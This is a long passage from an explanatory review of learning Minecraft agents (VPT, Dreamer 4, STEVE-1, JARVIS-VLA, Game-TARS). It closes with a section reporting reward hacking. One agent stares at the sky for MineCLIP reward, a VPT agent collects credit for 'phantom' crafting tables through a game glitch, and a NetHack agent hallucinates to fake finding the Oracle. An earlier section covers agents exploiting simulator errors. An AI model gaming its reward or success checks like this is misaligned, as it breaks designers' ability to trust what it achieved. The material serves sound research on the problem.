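Most of the improvement over the early-game model didn't require a world model. A policy cloned from scratch on relevant parts of the contractor recordings, without task instructions, made crafting tables in 63.8% of games and stone pickaxes in 8.8%. This is surprising because in the VPT experiments, models cloned from up to 1,000 hours of contractor recordings made no crafting tables before fine-tuning. The new policy was trained on more recordings, with a sharper picture and data chosen for the tasks, and nobody has tested which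 of these differences mattered most. Recorded play seems to be more useful for direct imitation than the VPT results suggested, at least for the early game.

Dreamer 4 also still performs far worse than the VPT agent that practised in the real game and found diamonds in almost 20% of its ten-minute games. That agent had about 200,000 hours of real practice, which Dreamer 4 is designed to avoid.

### How much of the video needs labels

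The diamond agent had the true actions for all of its video. In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained world models on the full set of recordings but gave them the actions for 0, 10, 100, 1,000 or all 2,541 hours. For the rest, the models received a placeholder for the unknown actions.

Each model then received some unfamiliar video and the player's next actions, and generated 16 frames. These were compared with the real frames using two standard measures of picture similarity, PSNR, which compares individual pixels, and SSIM, which compares local structure. On both measures, the model trained without actions was set at 0% and the model trained with all of them at 100%.

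| Hours with actions | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |

About 100 hours of labelled video was therefore nearly enough, the same amount that Baker and colleagues estimated for their inverse dynamics model. VPT uses the labels to guess the missing actions, while Dreamer 4 learns how the game looks from all of the video and needs the labels only to learn what the controls do.

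The researchers also tested whether this knowledge carries over to unfamiliar places. They gave a model actions only for the Overworld, the normal Minecraft landscape, and video without actions from the Nether and the End, which look very different. In those two regions, the model reached 76% on PSNR and 80% on SSIM.

These results are encouraging for learning from internet video, but they cover only 0.8 seconds of prediction at a time. Hafner and colleagues didn't train an agent inside the model that had 100 hours of actions. Such an agent would also need recorded or inferred actions to imitate, and some way to learn the reward.

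### Profiting from the simulator's mistakes

An agent that trains on predictions can learn to exploit errors in them. Let J(π) be the reward that a policy would earn in the real game, and Ĵ(π) the reward that the world model and reward head predict. Then

Ĵ(π) = J(π) + error(π).

Training selects policies with a high Ĵ. A policy can achieve this by playing well or by finding situations where the error is large and positive. Even if the predictions are accurate on average, training favours the policies for which they are too optimistic.

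An agent that practises in a learned simulator could learn to exploit the simulator's errors. When Hafner and colleagues had a person try to build a wall in Oasis, an older Minecraft simulator, the simulator added large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks. An agent rewarded for building walls there could learn to place two blocks and wait for the simulator to add the rest, a strategy that would leave it with only two blocks in the real game. The reward head could cause a similar problem if it scored some ordinary stone as a newly mined diamond, since the agent would learn to seek out that kind of stone.

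Dreamer 3 has some protection against this because it keeps playing the real game. If it tries a trick that works only in its predictions, the world model learns from the recorded failure. Dreamer 4 has no such correction, so its design has to keep the world model's errors small or stop the policy from reaching them.

Several features of the training method should limit the harm from errors in the world model. Rollouts begin at real moments in the recordings, and the KL penalty discourages actions that people rarely took, for which the world model has seen few examples. Training uses only the sign of the advantage, so one absurdly high predicted reward can't outweigh everything else. But if an error makes the same useless action look slightly good every time, training will still reinforce that action.

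A simulator trained mostly on successful play might predict success whatever the agent did, so the researchers trained its predictions only on the ordinary mix of recordings and used the selected successes for imitation. They also prevented the predicted frames from depending on the task. Otherwise, the model could have learned that a diamond was likely to appear whenever the task was to mine one.

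Hafner and colleagues checked the simulator by having a person try 16 tasks in it, such as building a wall, riding a boat and using a furnace. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4, five in the larger version of Oasis and none in Lucid, another simulator. However, Dreamer 4's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. These inventory errors could affect crafting rewards, because crafted items appear in the inventory.

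After training in the simulator, the policy made more iron pickaxes in real Minecraft, and made them faster. This is the best evidence that exploiting the simulator's errors wasn't a serious problem overall, because a policy that had mainly learned to do that should have become worse at the real game. It could still have learned some useless habits along with the useful ones.

The paper doesn't compare predicted rewards with rewards in the real game, or report how often the reward head was wrong. It also has no experiment without the KL penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed. A useful test would be to track both kinds of reward during training. If the predicted reward kept rising while performance in the real game fell, the agent would be exploiting the model's errors. Hafner and colleagues suggest that future work could use a small amount of real play to correct the model.

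## Following instructions, and tasks that have no score

A policy cloned from video does what players tend to do next and can't take instructions. Dreamer 4 follows instructions, but only for the 20 tasks that its developers defined from the game's event log. Someone who wants a waterfall needs an agent that responds to ordinary language and a way to tell whether it succeeded, because the game doesn't record when a player makes a waterfall.

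### Steering VPT with players' commentary

Players often talk while they record, and sometimes announce what they are about to do. Baker and colleagues tried to use this commentary to make the VPT foundation model follow instructions. About 17,000 hours of their video had captions. They cut this video into 30-second pieces and gave every frame in a piece the same text, which was all the captions spoken during the piece plus the line before and the line after. An existing language model turned the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a small new network converted this list into a signal that was added to the policy's internal representation of each frame. The researchers then continued training the smaller foundation model from their reinforcement learning experiments, using behavioural cloning for four passes through the captioned video.

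The agent played 1,000 five-minute games under each of seven instructions, such as "I'm going to collect seeds". It travelled significantly farther from its starting point when told to explore or to find water than under most other instructions. It collected the most seeds when told to collect seeds and the most wood when told to chop wood. It gathered a lot of dirt when told either to collect dirt or to dig as far as possible.

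Other instructions had little or no effect. The agent didn't gather flowers or hunt animals on request, and after watching videos of its games, the researchers weren't convinced that "I'm going to make a house" brought it any closer to building one. They also opened a crafting menu for the agent, gave it materials and told it what to make. When they asked for a wooden pickaxe and it had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one.

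Baker and colleagues attribute the pickaxe result to players' habits. Players who can make a stone pickaxe hardly ever make the weaker wooden one, so the open menu and the materials already predict the next action well. The captions are also a poor guide to the player's actions. A player may chop wood while talking about yesterday's game, or say they will build a house and then spend ten minutes looking for a place to put it. A policy trained on these captions and actions can get a low loss without using the text much, which is probably why the instructions worked best for simple things that players do often. Baker and colleagues considered the steering "still too weak to be practically useful".

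### Matching video clips with text

MineCLIP, which Fan and colleagues released in 2022, scores how well a short Minecraft clip matches a text description. One network turns the clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and another does the same for the text. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, with a maximum of 1 when they point in the same direction.

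The networks learned from online Minecraft videos paired with their transcripts. Training was contrastive, which means that the model had to give each clip a higher score with its own transcript than with the transcripts of other clips. For clips v₁, …, v_N and their transcripts y₁, …, y_N, the usual loss of this kind is

L = −Σ log [exp(s(v_i, y_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(s(v_i, y_j)/τ)],

where s is the score and τ is a number that controls how strongly differences in score count. The fraction is close to 1 when clip i matches its own transcript much better than any other.

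Here, too, a single transcript may have nothing to do with what is on the screen. But over many videos, people say "tree" more often when a tree is in view, and the model can learn such regularities without choosing any actions. A high score means only that a clip resembles video in which people use those words, which causes problems when the score is used as a reward.

### STEVE-1

Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues combined MineCLIP with VPT in *STEVE-1* (2023). They first trained the policy to reach goals given as MineCLIP embeddings of video, then trained a second model to turn written instructions into such embeddings.

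For the first step, the researchers needed examples of play labelled with goals, and they took the labels from what happened later in each recording. Suppose a recording shows a player walking to a tree, chopping it and picking up a log. The researchers pick a moment near the end and compute the MineCLIP embedding of the 16 frames leading up to it, which is less than a second of play. They then label all the earlier steps in that stretch with this embedding, as if the player had been trying to reach it from the start. This method, called hindsight relabelling, turns every stretch of play into a successful example of reaching something, and nobody has to write a description.

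The policy learns by behavioural cloning with the goal as an extra input:

L = −Σ log p(a_t | o₁, …, o_t, z₁, …, z_t),

where z_t is the goal embedding at step t. The goals change at random intervals of 15 to 200 steps, so the agent also learns to switch from one to another. The training data came to 54 million frames, or about 750 hours. Most were OpenAI's contractor recordings, and 15 million came from games played by VPT agents.

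The second model, called the prior, takes MineCLIP's embedding of an instruction and produces an embedding of a clip that could show it being carried out. The researchers trained it on 2,000 short, hand-labelled clips, less than 30 minutes of play in total. They added 8,000 instructions written by a language model and used MineCLIP to find matching clips. After they removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig" and retrained the prior, the agent could still dig holes and collect dirt on request. MineCLIP already connected those words with the right kind of video, so they didn't need to be in the prior's training data.

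#### Making the agent pay attention

This policy also often ignored its goal and did what players usually do. The remedy, classifier-free guidance, comes from image generation. During training, the researchers hid the goal 10% of the time, so the same network learned to act with and without one. During play, they run it both ways at every step and exaggerate the difference:

logits = (1 + λ) · f(frames, goal) − λ · f(frames).

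The logits are the network's raw scores for the possible actions, before it converts them into probabilities. In terms of probabilities, each action gets a weight proportional to

p(a | goal) × [p(a | goal) / p(a)]^λ,

so an action gains if the goal makes it more likely and loses if the goal makes it less likely.

Suppose an agent with no goal digs with probability 10% and does something else with probability 90%. When asked for dirt, it digs with probability only 20%. With λ = 5, digging gets a weight of 0.2 × 2⁵ = 6.4 and the alternative gets 0.8 × (0.8/0.9)⁵ ≈ 0.44, so the agent digs about 94% of the time.

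The best values of λ were between 5 and 7. With guidance, the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as without it. These gains are about one order of magnitude, although Lifshitz and colleagues write that guidance improves performance "by orders of magnitude".

#### What it could do

Training took four graphics processors and about $60 of computing. That covers only the last step, since VPT and MineCLIP already existed. The researchers estimate that this step added about 1% to the computing already used. When they trained the same design from random weights, it learned to collect dirt fairly well but couldn't find and chop down trees.

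The table compares STEVE-1, given written instructions, with two VPT agents: the early-game model, which takes no instructions, and the model trained on captions. Each number is STEVE-1's result divided by the VPT agent's.

| | Early-game model | Captioned model |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 75 | 3.3 |
| Seeds | 22 | 8.1 |
| Wood | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Distance travelled | 4.3 | 2.2 |

The captioned model's games lasted twice as long, so the second column understates the improvement in speed. However, the captioned model had no guidance. When the researchers turned guidance off in STEVE-1, the amount of wood it collected fell by much more than a factor of 4.4, though they measured this with video goals instead of text. Guidance may therefore explain most of STEVE-1's lead on wood, and it might have helped the captioned model too.

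Lifshitz and colleagues report that STEVE-1 reliably completes 12 of 13 early-game tasks. Eleven of these are simple, such as chopping a tree, swimming or opening the inventory. For tasks with nothing to count, they used MineCLIP to measure how close any moment of the game came to the goal. But MineCLIP also supplied the agent's goals, so if it confuses two activities, the agent may do the wrong one and still score well. The counts of dirt, wood and seeds don't have this problem.

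The wording of an instruction greatly affects the result. "Get dirt" yielded 9.2 blocks on average, while "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt" yielded 26.7. A short video of the task often worked better than any text, perhaps because it is less ambiguous.

STEVE-1's main limitation is how far ahead its goals can be. In training, goals were at most 200 steps (ten seconds) ahead. Allowing more distant goals made the agent worse at the tested tasks, because many of the actions a player takes 20 seconds before an event are unrelated to that event. STEVE-1 can't obtain a diamond or build a house, and it struggles to craft a boat or a bookcase.

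The agent does better when a task is split into steps. It almost never built a tower when it was given only a video of one being built. When it was first given the goal of collecting dirt and later switched to the tower, it succeeded half the time. The same approach produced wooden planks in 70% of games. But a person had to choose the steps and decide in advance how long each should last.

### Tasks that only people can judge

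Checking whether a house suits the village around it is harder to automate than counting dirt. The MineRL BASALT competitions, held in 2021 and 2022, used four tasks that are hard to score automatically: finding a cave, making a waterfall and taking a picture of it, building a pen with animals inside next to a village house, and building a new house in the style of a village.

Even the simplest of these tasks is difficult to write a reward function for. A rule that gives points for being underground in the dark would also reward an agent for digging a hole and standing in it. For the house, a rule would need to define the village's style, what counts as a house and how much damage to the neighbours' property is acceptable. The organisers gave each task a short written description and had people judge the results.

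The judges watched videos of two players attempting the same task and decided which had done better. A rating system like those used in online games turned these comparisons into a ranking. Some of the videos showed human players, so the ranking also compared the agents with people.

Teams could choose their own methods, but they weren't allowed to extract hidden information from the simulator. Otherwise an agent could have looked up the position of the nearest cave and walked there without learning to recognise one.

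The 2021 winners, a team called KAIROS, relied heavily on hand-written rules. Their program, described in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks in Minecraft* (2021), moved through a fixed series of stages. It navigated with a policy cloned from human play, and used an image classifier to recognise things such as caves and determine when to start the next stage. It built structures by following rules the team had written.

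OpenAI released VPT before the 2022 competition, and several of the leading teams built on it. The second-placed team used the search method from *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*. The method runs the current frames through a VPT model, finds the most similar moment in a collection of human games, and copies what the player did next. When the two situations no longer look alike, it searches again. It uses VPT's ability to recognise situations, but doesn't train a new policy. The winning team, GoUp, again combined learned components with hand-written ones.

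The organisers later published the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset. It contains about 14,000 videos of people doing the four tasks, which amount to 26 million image-action pairs, or around 360 hours of play. It also includes more than 3,000 of the pairwise judgements, so researchers can compare a new agent with earlier ones and with people. Human players ranked clearly above every agent.

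These results suggest that VPT was useful but not enough on its own, since both winning teams also built a good deal of knowledge about the tasks into their programs. The judgements are less informative about an agent's absolute quality, because an agent can win most of its comparisons with other agents and still build something unrecognisable as a house.

### Language models with a keyboard and mouse

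Since 2025, the leading instruction-following agents have been built on vision-language models, which are already trained on images and text from the web. Researchers train these models further to output key presses and mouse movements when given an image and an instruction. The result is called a vision-language-action model.

*JARVIS-VLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built a Minecraft agent from Qwen2-VL, an open model with seven billion weights. A language model produces text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. The researchers reassigned the 51 tokens that the model used least, 22 to mouse movements and 29 to keys and buttons. The model can therefore produce actions the same way it produces text.

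Before imitating any gameplay, the model was trained on questions about Minecraft. The training data included about 277,000 text entries on how the game works, 35,000 frames with captions and questions, and 404,000 examples of locating objects in a picture. The model then learned to act from the OpenAI contractor recordings, games played by earlier agents, including VPT, and automatically generated examples of crafting and smelting.

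The researchers then fine-tuned the model on more than 100 recorded attempts at each test task and ran each task at least 30 times. The table shows average success rates in percent. The "imitation only" model started from the same point as JARVIS-VLA but learned from recorded play without the questions.

| | Mining | Killing | Crafting | Smelting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, cloned | 33 | 44 | 41 | 5 |
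| STEVE-1 | 54 | 38 | 57 | 33 |
| Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned on the test tasks only | 79 | 84 | 60 | 7 |
| Qwen2-VL, imitation only | 75 | 86 | 65 | 29 |
| JARVIS-VLA | 88 | 95 | 77 | 70 |

The comparison with STEVE-1 isn't fair, because STEVE-1 was not fine-tuned on the test tasks. The third row shows how much fine-tuning matters, because an ordinary vision-language model beat STEVE-1 in three of the four categories after learning only from recordings of those tasks. The last two rows are a better comparison, and they show that learning about Minecraft before learning to act helped in every category, most of all in smelting, even though JARVIS-VLA used only 21% as much recorded play as the model above it.

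#### More games and more data

*OpenHA* (2025) has made such comparisons less dependent on a few chosen tasks by introducing nearly 1,000 hand-checked tasks, which agents attempt in worlds and at starting points that are new to them. The tasks fall into three groups: moving around and interacting with objects, using menus, and combat.

*Game-TARS* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, reports results on more than 800 tasks in the same three groups. Its agent learned from over 20,000 hours of play in several hundred games, as well as from ordinary text and images and from recordings of people using software. The agent sends raw mouse movements, clicks and key presses, so the same actions work in every game.

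Like the captioned VPT model, the ByteDance agent learned partly from what players said. But these players were told to explain their thinking aloud at least three times a minute, so their words related more directly to their play. Software transcribed the speech, removed noise and moved each thought next to the action it seemed to explain. The recordings also included the true key presses, so there was no need to infer them from video.

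The recorder logged actions slightly late, so a frame could already show the effect of the key press the policy was supposed to predict. A policy trained on this data would learn to infer actions from their results, like an inverse dynamics model, and would fail in a live game, where the results haven't happened yet. The researchers corrected the delay by tracking the mouse cursor in the video and matching its path to the recorded movements.

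They also had to stop the agent from copying its own last action, a problem that may have made VPT's early clones stand still. In their recordings, more than 90% of actions were the same as the one before. VPT's developers had removed the idle frames, but ByteDance's researchers object that waiting is sometimes the right thing to do. They kept every frame and gave repeated actions less weight:

ω = (1/2)^(k−1),

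where k is 1 for a new action, 2 for its first repetition, and so on. The 60 presses needed to chop a log then count for about as much as two ordinary steps.

With this weighting, the model predicted 47% of recorded actions correctly, down from 59%, but its accuracy on steps where the action changed rose from 12% to 39%. In the game, its success rate in combat rose from 14.5% to 22.2%. This is the clearest evidence so far that a policy can score well on recordings just by repeating its previous action.

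To train the model to follow instructions, the researchers also randomly reassigned keys in the training data and described the new controls in the text. For example, X might move the player forward instead of W. The model then had to use the text to choose the right key, because pressing W as usual would be wrong.

The next table gives the success rates from *Game-TARS*, in percent. UI-TARS-1.5 is an agent originally designed for operating desktop software.

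| Agent | Moving and interacting | Menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 6.0 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| STEVE-1 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| JARVIS-VLA | 30.0 | 25.1 | 18.5 |
| OpenHA | 30.1 | 32.5 | 31.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | 31.0 |
| Game-TARS, trained on games only | 50.4 | 39.1 | 38.1 |
| Game-TARS, mini version | 72.0 | 55.4 | 66.1 |

The older agents do far worse on the new tasks than in their developers' own tests. STEVE-1 reliably completed 12 of 13 tasks chosen by its developers but succeeds at only 3% to 8% of the new ones. JARVIS-VLA's success rate drops from 95% at killing particular creatures to 18.5% in combat generally. The new tasks are more varied, and JARVIS-VLA attempts them without the practice it had on each of the earlier ones.

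ByteDance's researchers claim about twice the success rate of the previous best model. Their model's success rate is 2.1 times that of UI-TARS-1.5 in combat, but only 1.7 times for moving and interacting and 1.5 times for menus. The improvement is still large, and much of it seems to come from data unrelated to Minecraft. In a separate experiment, adding 200 billion tokens of training data from other games raised success in Minecraft from 42% to 65%. Adding general images, text and recordings from other software brought it to 72%.

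However, the tasks are short. The researchers set up each world so that the agent could finish within 600 steps, which is 30 seconds at VPT's speed. They also chose tasks that a program can easily check, so these scores don't show whether the agent could build a house that people would like.

#### From short tasks to long ones

A high success rate on short tasks doesn't guarantee success on long ones, because the agent can fail at any step. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a planner, GPT-4o, to a smaller vision-language-action model. GPT-4o uses recent frames to choose the next step from a list of things the smaller model can do, and the smaller model carries it out with the mouse and keyboard.

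With STEVE-1, a person set the length of each step in advance. HiSTEVE has a separate network that estimates from the last 0.8 seconds of video whether the current step is finished. After two "finished" estimates in a row, the system stops and checks the screen before going on. On a balanced set of 4,674 examples from human play, this network was right 86% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5, which hadn't been trained for the task.

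Tang and colleagues also found that moving around and using menus interfere with each other during training, partly because the same mouse movement has a different effect in each. When they gave the model separate tokens and internal scaling factors for the two, its success on 20 short tasks rose from 41% to 81%, and to 85% with the planner.

That last figure comes from only three attempts at each task. On the larger OpenHA set of tasks, HiSTEVE averaged 37.4%, barely above the best OpenHA agent's 36.8%, and did slightly worse than that agent at menus and combat. Tang and colleagues call their short-task results state of the art, but their comparison leaves out Game-TARS, whose mini version averages about 64% on what appears to be a very similar set of tasks. The two papers report somewhat different scores for the same older agents, so their tests weren't identical, but that is unlikely to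 explain such a large gap.

HiSTEVE's 14 long tasks are more informative. They include making an iron tool from nothing, returning to a camp, and recovering after a tool breaks. The agent received only the final goal. It succeeded in 43% of games about gathering and crafting and 29% of games about exploring and remembering places, but in only 14% each of games about recovering from problems and open-ended games.

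Reinforcement learning raised the model's success on short tasks from 65% to 81% but did not improve its average on long ones. Changing only how the steps were managed raised the share of long goals the agent achieved from 11%, with steps of fixed length, to 25%, with the full system of checking, remembering and replanning.

Menus remain a common cause of failure. The agent sometimes puts part of a recipe into the crafting grid correctly but then fails to finish it or take out the result. Its next attempt starts with a half-filled grid, which the players it learned from rarely left behind.

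## When the agent exploits the reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn more reward, but the reward only roughly measures what its designers want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) defines reward hacking as finding "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". Reward hacking is one kind of shortcut failure, which is any behaviour that satisfies the training signal, or a cue the agent has learned, without doing what the designers intended.

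Reward hacking has two main sources. The reward may measure the wrong thing, so the agent can score well within the game's rules without doing the intended task. Or the reward may be reasonable, but a bug in the game lets the agent collect it without doing the task. Designers usually fix the first by changing the reward and the second by changing the game, although many cases involve both.

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built them, because researchers mostly share such stories informally. To judge such an account, readers need to know what earned the reward, what the designers wanted, what the agent did, how often, and who saw it. The behaviour must also score well, because an agent that behaves oddly and earns almost nothing has failed to learn rather than exploited the reward.

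### Tricks and dead ends

Some surprising behaviour is just good play. The best VPT agent burned its old wooden pickaxes as furnace fuel once it had moved on to iron tools. Baker and colleagues had expected it to burn coal, but the agent still made real iron ingots, as they wanted, and lost only tools it no longer needed.

An agent that digs straight down for cobblestone and leaves its crafting table behind gets the next reward quickly but makes later ones harder to get. It isn't exploiting the reward, since the designers did want it to collect cobblestone.

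The sticks that the randomly initialised VPT agent collected are a less obvious case. Players normally make sticks from planks, but this agent occasionally got some from leaves, which sometimes drop them.

An untrained agent would find the leaves first because they break after about six attack presses in a row, while a log takes 60. An agent that decided by coin flip whether to press attack would break a leaf block in about six seconds on average, if it kept aiming at it. But only about one leaf block in 50 drops any sticks, so collecting 16 sticks this way would take roughly an hour, and a training game lasts ten minutes.

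Even 16 sticks would be worth only 1 of the 40 points for the full list of items. The agent also can't progress with sticks alone, because it still needs planks for a crafting table and its first pickaxe.

Baker and colleagues' records of the items the agent obtained show that it "occasionally" got sticks by breaking leaves, but they don't give a more precise rate. The game allows players to get sticks this way, and the agent earned almost no reward for it, so this is better described as a dead end than as reward hacking. It does show how an exploit could arise, because the designers rewarded sticks as a step towards a pickaxe, and an agent can obtain them without taking the steps before. If sticks had earned as much reward as diamonds, repeatedly breaking leaves would have been a serious problem.

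### Looking at the sky instead of hunting

MineCLIP scores how well a short clip matches a text description, so its score can serve as a reward for tasks that have no reward function. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (Jiang, Yue and colleagues, 2023) used it this way to train agents on eight short tasks. In one, the agent starts on a grassy plain with a diamond sword and has 500 steps to kill a chicken that appears nearby.

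At each step, the agent receives

r = r_task + 0.1 × max(P − 1/N, 0).

The first part of the reward, r_task, is 100 points for killing the chicken and zero otherwise. The second part comes from MineCLIP, which computes how well the latest 16 frames match the task description compared with other descriptions. P is the probability it assigns to the task description, and N is the total number of descriptions. Subtracting 1/N means the agent earns nothing from this part for a clip that matches the task no better than chance.

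Jiang and colleagues noticed that the agent trained with the released version of MineCLIP tended to keep looking at the sky. They don't say how often it did this. Its success rate at the end of training averaged 0.0% over four runs.

The agent can exploit a similarity score because the score rewards what is on the screen at each step, whether or not the agent is getting closer to killing a chicken. The score also depends on what MineCLIP learned from videos and their transcripts, and Jiang and colleagues found that many of these matched badly. If clips of the sky score well for the chicken description, the agent can earn points by staring at the sky.

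How much could it earn? Training used a discount factor of 0.99, so even an agent that got the maximum MineCLIP reward at every step would collect less than

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 points.

Killing a chicken 100 steps from now is worth 100 × 0.99^100, or about 37 points. An agent that could catch chickens reliably would therefore do much better by hunting than by looking at the sky. But an agent that almost never catches one gets almost nothing from the 100-point reward, so the small, steady reward for looking at the sky is the best it has found. Once it spends its games looking up, it also gets very little practice at hunting.

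The agent is probably reward hacking when it looks at the sky, but the evidence is incomplete. Jiang and colleagues inferred from the agent's behaviour that looking at the sky earned a high reward, but they don't report the scores of the sky clips. Running MineCLIP on those clips, and on clips of the agent chasing a chicken, would show whether their inference is correct.

### Rewarding the agent for getting closer

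Jiang and colleagues tried to fix the reward in two ways, first by cleaning up the training data. They transcribed the videos again with better speech recognition, kept passages that mentioned things in the game, and cut each clip down to the part that best matched the words. They then trained a new MineCLIP on the better-matching half of 1.28 million pairs of clips and text.

MineCLIP also tends to give a similar, high score whenever the right animal is in view, so an agent gets little extra reward for walking up to a distant cow. Jiang and colleagues' second change was meant to make the score rise as the agent progresses. They used the animal's size on the screen as a sign of progress, since an animal looks bigger as the agent approaches. Their modified model is called CLIP4MC.

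The researchers first tried giving less weight to training clips in which the target was small, but this didn't work, because the model still learned to separate matching clips from non-matching ones. They then changed the labels themselves. When the target in a clip is small, training sometimes swaps that clip with one that doesn't match the text. The probability of a swap is

P_swap = 0.5 × max(0, 1 − size / 0.02),

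where size is the fraction of the picture that the target fills. A cow that fills 2% of the picture or more is never swapped. At 1% the probability is 25%, and at 0.5% it is 37.5%. The model therefore becomes less confident about clips with distant targets and gives them lower scores.

The table shows how often agents trained with each reward succeeded at hunting, in percent.

| Target | Released MineCLIP | MineCLIP with cleaner data | CLIP4MC |
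|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 11.6 | 17.3 | 39.8 |
| Sheep | 28.5 | 33.0 | 45.9 |
| Pig | 1.5 | 14.1 | 30.6 |
| Chicken | 0.0 | 15.3 | 26.1 |

On average, success at hunting rose from about 10% with the released MineCLIP to 20% with cleaner data and 36% with CLIP4MC. The three rewards worked about equally well for milking a cow and shearing a sheep, and the differences in fighting spiders and zombies were fairly small. Jiang and colleagues attribute the larger differences in hunting to the need to chase the animals. Cows, sheep, pigs and chickens run away after the agent hits them, so the agent has to keep catching up, whereas spiders and zombies come to the agent.

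The overall improvement from the released MineCLIP to CLIP4MC is convincing. How much each change contributed is less clear, because the results with cleaner data varied a lot between runs. For chickens, the average was 15.3% with a standard error of 10.6 points, so cleaner data may have helped much more or much less than the average indicates. This uncertainty also weakens the case that bad transcripts caused the sky-gazing, although they remain the most plausible explanation.

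Size on screen is still only a proxy for progress, and an agent could exploit it too. The obvious way would be to follow a chicken closely without ever hitting it. The chicken would fill the screen and the score would stay high, whereas killing it would presumably end the game and stop the reward from MineCLIP.

With the settings that Jiang and colleagues used, an agent that knows how to use its sword earns more reward by killing the chicken than by following it. Killing it is worth 100 points, while following it for the rest of the game is worth less than 10. But this gap depends on the factor of 0.1 that multiplies the MineCLIP reward. With a factor of 1, following the chicken could be worth nearly 100 points. The researchers tried factors of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 on two tasks with all three models, and 0.1 worked best in five of the six comparisons. They don't report any agents that followed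 animals without attacking them.

Some tasks also have no target to measure the distance to. In a digging task, for example, the hole doesn't exist until the agent digs it. Jiang and colleagues limited the swap probability to 50% partly to preserve what MineCLIP had already learned about such tasks. On the hole-digging task, the agent trained with CLIP4MC scored well above random play but below the agent trained with the original MineCLIP. However, the original MineCLIP also produced the scores, so the test favoured the agent trained with it and can't show which agent dug better holes.

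### Phantom crafting

The clearest Minecraft exploit involves VPT. The VPT paper doesn't mention it in its discussion of reinforcement learning, and the first detailed account came four years later, in *AI Finds A Way*. Jeff Clune worked on both, so the account comes from someone close to the experiment.

Minecraft's crafting menu has a recipe book, and when a player clicks on a recipe, the game fills the crafting grid with the ingredients. Dharna and colleagues describe a glitch: if the player clicks on an item and closes the inventory before the grid has filled, the item can appear in the inventory even though the game hasn't crafted it. The player keeps the ingredients but can't use the item.

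The reward function counted a crafting table as obtained even when the game did not count it as crafted, so an agent could earn the reward without having a table. Baker and colleagues wanted the agent to make tables because it needs a real one for nearly everything that follows.

This fits the definition of reward hacking much better than the example of sticks from leaves. The agent used a bug in the game that the designers hadn't anticipated to get full credit for something it hadn't done. Dharna and colleagues write that the agent learned to do this during training, but they don't say how often it happened or how the researchers discovered it.

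The limit on rewarded items may have made this worse. Agents earned points for only one crafting table, so once an agent had collected that reward for a phantom table, it would have earned nothing directly for making a real one. It could still have gained by using the real table to make a pickaxe, but it would first have had to make pickaxes often enough to learn that the table was worth making.

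#### Two accounts that don't match

Dharna and colleagues report that phantom crafting occurred when the researchers started reinforcement learning from the VPT foundation model. They say the researchers suspected it was the main reason this agent failed to learn even what it needed for a pickaxe, which they call one of the easier tools to make.

This conflicts with the published results. An agent without a real crafting table could get at most 4 points, from logs, planks, sticks and the phantom table. The agent that started from the foundation model averaged about 13 points and learned to mine iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe, so it can't have been stuck at the crafting table in most of its games.

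The story might describe an earlier training run that never appeared in the paper, or the item might have been different. The published agent made furnaces but never smelted iron in them. If some or all of those furnaces were never actually crafted, the agent would have collected the reward for a furnace but had nothing to smelt with, and the missing tool would be the iron pickaxe. This is only a guess, but the researchers could check it by comparing the number of furnaces the reward function counted with the number the game recorded as crafted.

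Dharna and colleagues are also imprecise about other details. They write that the researchers used reinforcement learning for tasks such as building a house and running a farm, but the VPT paper describes it only for the diamond pickaxe. Their specific explanation of the glitch is good evidence that the exploit existed, but their account is weaker evidence about how far the agent got and what stopped it.

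#### Why a better start may have helped

The exploit reportedly didn't occur when training started from the early-game model, which had been trained to imitate players' first few minutes. Dharna and colleagues give two reasons. This model was already more likely to gather resources and craft properly, so it was less likely to settle on the glitch. It also reached later items more often, and an agent that regularly uses real tables to make pickaxes loses a lot of reward when it makes a phantom table instead.

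The second part agrees with how reinforcement learning works. Suppose a phantom table earns 1 point and a real one earns 1 point plus a chance at another 10 points later. If the agent gets those later points only once in a thousand games, the real table is worth an extra 0.01 points, and the few seconds that the phantom saves could matter more. If the agent gets them half of the time, the real table is worth an extra 5 points. (These numbers are invented and ignore discounting.)

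The early-game model was first trained on all of the foundation model's video, although Dharna and colleagues write that it learned only from the first few minutes of play.

### An imaginary Oracle

A similar exploit in NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game displayed as text, helps show what went wrong with the crafting table. In one standard test for learning agents, the agent must find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the dungeon's fourth and ninth levels. To get there, it has to fight, find its way and survive for a long time, and earlier learning methods often failed.

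In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent on this test with an extra reward for what a language model judged to look like progress. Dharna and colleagues report that the agent reached a success rate of 40%, far higher than before. When the researchers watched its games, they found that it wasn't going down to the Oracle.

The agent stayed on the first level and looked for a monster called a yellow mold. After it killed and ate one, its character began to hallucinate, which in NetHack makes every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance at random. Eventually, a monster next to the agent would look like the Oracle. The success check used only what was displayed, so it recorded that the agent had found the Oracle.

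In both games, the check relied on a sign that normally accompanies the real achievement. An item in the inventory normally means the player has crafted or found it, and an Oracle on the screen normally means the player has reached it. The researchers had no reason to distinguish the sign from the achievement until an agent found a way to produce the sign alone.

The NetHack case is better documented than the Minecraft one because it includes a success rate and the sequence of actions the researchers saw in the recordings. A high score is a poor way to detect reward hacking, since the 40% success rate in NetHack looked like a breakthrough until someone watched the games.

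### Do more capable agents exploit more?

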